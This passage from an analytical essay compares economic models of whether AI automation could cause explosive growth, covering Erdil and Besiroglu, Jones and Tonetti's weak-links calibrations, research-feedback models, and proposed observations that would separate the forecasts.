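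A is technology, and K is everything that investment can increase, which now includes AI workers. Technology grows as in Jones's idea equation, with research spending in place of population. Growth keeps accelerating if

ψ / (1 − φ) + β > 1

Bloom and his colleagues' US data put the first term at about 0.32, so β has to exceed 0.68. This means that inputs that investment can't increase, such as land, must account for less than 32% of output. Jones's simulated farming economy had to meet the same condition to escape poverty. With modern research returns, it would narrowly miss the condition, but an economy in which fixed inputs account for a tenth of output would easily meet it.

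Passing the test doesn't guarantee a quick explosion. If ψ and β are both 1, the equations approach a power law with B at about 0.24. The singularity would then be about 137 years away for an economy growing 3% a year once AI workers are available, and about 41 years away for one growing 10%.

Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate how fast an economy could grow by adding AI workers and machines without any new ideas. In this model, growth exceeds 30% a year if

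cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

If a fifth of output is saved, the limit is about $15,000. The estimated cost of an AI worker is also about $15,000, which leaves no margin. This estimate assumes current hardware prices and an AI worker that needs as much computation as a human brain, about 10^15 operations a second. At the same saving rate, a cost of $50,000 would give growth of about 13% a year, and $150,000 about 6%, before subtracting wear. But falling hardware prices would raise growth.

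They add a third possibility, that automating many tasks within a few years could cause a surge in growth even if it later faded.

Their paper also cites the historical record as support for semi-endogenous models. But they write that the basic picture "still seems persuasive" even if these models don't explain economic history well, so a failed hindcast removes one piece of supporting evidence without invalidating the calculation.

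Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth from AI, and regulation is among the strongest. They reply that blocking explosive growth would probably take lasting worldwide coordination while AI keeps getting cheaper to train. They find many other objections too vague. For example, critics who say that land or physical limits will stop growth rarely calculate the growth rate at which those limits would apply. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warn against high confidence because the models are being applied far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

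The condition for acceleration assumes that β stays constant. If AI work becomes abundant while another input stays scarce, that input's share of income could grow until the condition fails.

### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a growth model around this kind of scarcity. They treat production as a set of tasks that can't easily stand in for one another, so the scarcest tasks, or weak links, limit the total. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is 1/2, output from two equally important tasks follows

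1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂

If each task is at 2, output is 1. Raising one task to infinity only doubles output.

They set σ at 0.3, which makes the limits tighter. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, and making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by about 1%. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by less than a fifth, but would more than triple it if σ were 0.75. Their evidence for a low σ is that computing power has grown enormously since 2000 while computers' share of income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%.

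In the model, either workers or machines can do each task, and firms automate a task when machines become cheaper. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the firm gains nothing at first. It benefits later because machines improve faster than people.

To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far machines had taken them over at different dates. For US private business, the automated share rises from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Combining these estimates with official data, they calculate that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers'. If automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87% of later growth in total factor productivity (the part of growth that added labor and capital don't explain) would not have happened.

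These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If automation proceeded only half as fast, the lower bound of 3.6 points shrinks to 0.1.

To project future growth, they add an equation for ideas, using research returns from Bloom and his colleagues, and simulate the US economy from 2020. Machines everywhere improve as they have in private business in one calibration, and as they have in the computer industry in the other.

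| | Private business | Computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' advantage over workers (percentage points a year) | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth of income per person later | 2.5% by 2075 | 9.6% by 2040 |
| Strength of feedback (Φ) | 0.95 | 2.06 |

The results also depend on whether machines can eventually do every task. Jones and Tonetti try one case in which people always do 3% of tasks, one in which the human share shrinks toward zero but never reaches it, and one in which machines take over completely. With the private business calibration, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years. With the computer calibration, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. If they must, growth eventually falls to 0.5%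 a year, the assumed rate at which people improve.

### How sensitive the simulations are

Whether growth explodes when the human share shrinks toward zero depends on Φ, which combines the returns to research with the effect of ideas on production:

Φ = ψ / (1 − φ) × [θL + θK × k / (1 − k)]

θL and θK are the percentage gains in workers' and machines' productivity from 1% more ideas, and k is capital's long-run share of income. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. In a one-variable simplification, Φ − 1 plays the same part as B in the power law. For the computer calibration this gives a B of 1.06, and the formula 1/(B × g) puts the singularity about 23 years away. The full simulation takes about 40 years because the last human tasks hold growth back.

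For private business, Φ is just below 1, and growth settles in the very long run at

Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. With n at 1% a year, the result is 19%, although the economy takes a very long time to get close. If population stopped growing, as UN demographers expect for the world in the 2080s, the same formula gives zero.

Small changes in capital's share of income can push Φ past 1. The private business figure is based on an assumed long-run share of 36%, and Φ passes 1 at about 38%. The actual share was 42% in 2023. The March draft also lists a parameter value of 3.46, which in its own formula gives a capital share of 41% and a Φ of about 1.1. This looks like a slip, since the 3.93 listed beside it gives the reported 36%. Still, an economy that follows historical patterns could have a Φ above or below 1.

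Jones and Tonetti also give an approximate formula that links Φ to the automation rate and σ, which gives a Φ of about 1 for private business. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases Φ to 1.3, while halving the automation rate reduces it to about 0.6.

The published results have changed with each version. The February abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution (*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, 2026), put 2060 output 19% above what it would have been without the acceleration. The March version lowered this to 13%. Balsinde's summary of the economists' February talk (*Past Automation and Future AI*, 2026) gives machines an advantage of 5 points a year, compared with 3.6 in the March version. The slow case stays slow in every version, but the fast case is less stable, and slides that Jones presented in May (*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, 2026) raise its growth in 2040 from 9.6% to 13%.

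### Does matching seven decades validate the forecast?

Both calibrations match something in the US record, but one gives growth of 2.5% in 2075 and the other can give infinite income before 2060. We therefore can't use the record to choose between them. The right choice depends on whether AI will make the whole economy behave like the computer industry, and Jones and Tonetti expect a mix of the two.

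The good match with the past also comes partly from choosing parameters to reproduce the capital share, the automated share and recent growth. The simulations start in 2020, so they don't show whether the same equations, started in 1950, would have produced seven decades of fairly steady growth. That would be a demanding hindcast, because the feedback that speeds up growth after 2020 should have been at work before then, and something in the model would have to account for why growth didn't accelerate.

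Part of the acceleration that Jones and Tonetti project comes from their assumption that an unexplained drag on productivity, inferred from historical data to be 0.6% a year, slowly fades to zero. Its disappearance would eventually add 0.6 percentage points to growth, while the private business calibration projects a rise of only half a point by 2075. Depending on how quickly the drag fades, much of that early rise could have little to do with AI.

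Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects more broadly that nothing in the model is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks, although companies would have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks. The model also has only one stock of ideas, so AI research can't speed itself up separately from the rest of the economy. Coey suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment instead of population.

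Coey also doubts that the returns to research will stay fixed if AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work. If φ rose from −2 to −1, for example, Φ in the private business calibration would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode. But he doesn't estimate how much AI will change φ, and he acknowledges that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them.

The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. It argues that σ hardly matters once people no longer do the bottleneck tasks, and expects robots to match a typical human at general work around 2030. It also objects that the data in the Jones and Tonetti paper end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. That is a fair criticism of the slow calibration. But its own main evidence is the growing length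 of tasks that AI can complete on a computer, and extending that trend to physical work is also an extrapolation to new conditions.

### Feedback between research sectors

Progress in one field of research can speed up another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this feedback alongside an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

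Fields that would slow down on their own can accelerate together. Suppose that 1% more software knowledge raises the yearly increase in software knowledge by 0.6% and in hardware knowledge by 0.5%, and that 1% more hardware knowledge raises hardware's yearly increase by 0.6% and software's by 0.5%. If only software knowledge grows by 1%, its yearly increase rises by just 0.6%, so its growth rate falls. If both grow by 1%, each one's yearly increase rises by 1.1%, so both growth rates rise.

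With more fields, economists put all these responses into a matrix. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, a measure of the combined feedback, is above 1 (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). In the software and hardware example, the largest eigenvalue is 1.1.

In a simple simulation, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and automating 5% of other research sectors produces a singularity within six years. They calibrate the simulation to recent trends in AI progress, so a failed hindcast of GWP from 1700 doesn't count against it. But those trends cover only a few years, before anyone had fully automated software research, so they can't test the simulation's main prediction.

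Trammell and Korinek review models of full automation and find that automating all production would reliably raise growth dramatically, while automating only research might not. This is compatible with the result of the six-year simulation, because the simulation also includes some automation outside software and lets higher output pay for more research.

The contrast with Jones and Tonetti is largely due to the speed of automation. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's model initially automates only 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year in the private business calibration and 4% in the computer calibration.

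### Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research

Researchers can measure part of the feedback directly. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They multiply three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the result is above 1:

- The percentage increase in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort. Efficiency here means how little computation it takes to train a model of given ability. They estimate that efficiency and effort both roughly triple each year, so they set this at 1.
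- The proportional rise in research effort when AI becomes one point more capable on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.
- The rise in that index as algorithms become more efficient. They estimate it at 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency, which means that a doubling adds about 4.5 points.

They have almost no direct evidence on how much research effort responds to capability, so they work out how large the response would have to be. The threshold is 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each extra point of capability.

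Engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models made them four times as productive. Claude had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any productivity benefit, so a fourfold gain is about 9% a point. The gain over those 16 points would have to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is probably too high. They conclude that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining, though the feedback appears to be getting stronger.

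The conclusion depends on estimates that vary widely. Another estimate has algorithmic efficiency rising tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the 9% estimate would exceed it. But technical workers surveyed by METR, an organization that evaluates AI, reported productivity gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain over the same 16 points is just 4% a point, which is below the 7% threshold.

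Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Self-sustaining progress in AI wouldn't necessarily mean explosive economic growth. AI could become much better at improving algorithms, where results are easy to check, without improving as quickly at most other work. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

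A shortage of data or computing power could also weaken the feedback. Past improvements in algorithms may have depended on ever-larger training runs, in which case better algorithms would help less if computing power stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite several works on the shortage of good data, including a 2025 essay by Erdil, Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett. Erdil and Besiroglu named land, energy and capital as possible bottlenecks in their 2023 abstract.

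Fast progress isn't enough to show that the feedback sustains itself. In the model presented in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), progress can be rapid without self-amplification, and self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible. The paper's proposed measurements include how well improvements carry over into the next system and how long each development cycle takes. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) treats diminishing returns and limited computing power as the main constraints on the software feedback loop.

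### Which observations would separate the forecasts

The table shows that the forecasts already differ for 2030 and 2040. The rows for Roodman's equation refer to world output and leave out further shocks. Jones and Tonetti's figures are for US income per person and come from the March version of their paper.

| Forecast | Growth in 2030 (% a year) | Growth in 2040 (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman's B, singularity in 2047 | about 11 | about 26 |
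| Roodman's B, growth set to 3% in 2019 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Jones and Tonetti, private business | just over 2 | about 2.2 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry | 6.1 | 9.6 |
| Bayesian Investor | – | at least 30 |

A singularity in 2047 would require growth of about 9% in 2026, more than three times the UN's projection. In the computer calibration, income per person grows 4.2% a year from 2020, but in May 2026 Jones still described US growth as 2% a year. If the calibrated path applies at all, it must start later than it does in the simulation. Several years of US growth above 5% in the early 2030s would be strong evidence for that path.

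For decades, GDP statistics won't show whether growth is following the private business calibration or a steady path. In 2040 the two growth rates differ by about 0.2 percentage points a year, which ordinary booms and recessions would hide. By 2060 incomes are 13% higher under the calibration than on the steady path, but a modest change in education or population growth could have a similar effect.

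The share of income paid for computing could provide earlier evidence. If tasks are strong complements, that share should eventually fall as AI gets cheaper, as it did for computers. If it keeps rising while prices fall, AI is replacing other inputs more easily than a σ of 0.3 allows. This test would still take years, because the share can rise at first, as it did for computers in the late 1990s.

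AI companies could supply useful data within months. With each new model, they can measure how much a gain in capability raises research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomized trial, and ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI. A productivity gain well above 15% per point would suggest that the loop can sustain itself, unless the other two quantities had changed.

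The blogger Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general work around 2030, and reads Jones and Tonetti's slow calibration as putting that in the 2040s or later. What robots can do around 2030 will therefore help test the two forecasts. The six-year simulation by Davidson and colleagues isn't tied to a calendar date, because it starts only when AI has automated all software research and 5% of other research. If growth had not clearly risen several years after that, the simulation would be wrong about the strength of the feedback, the speed of automation or both.
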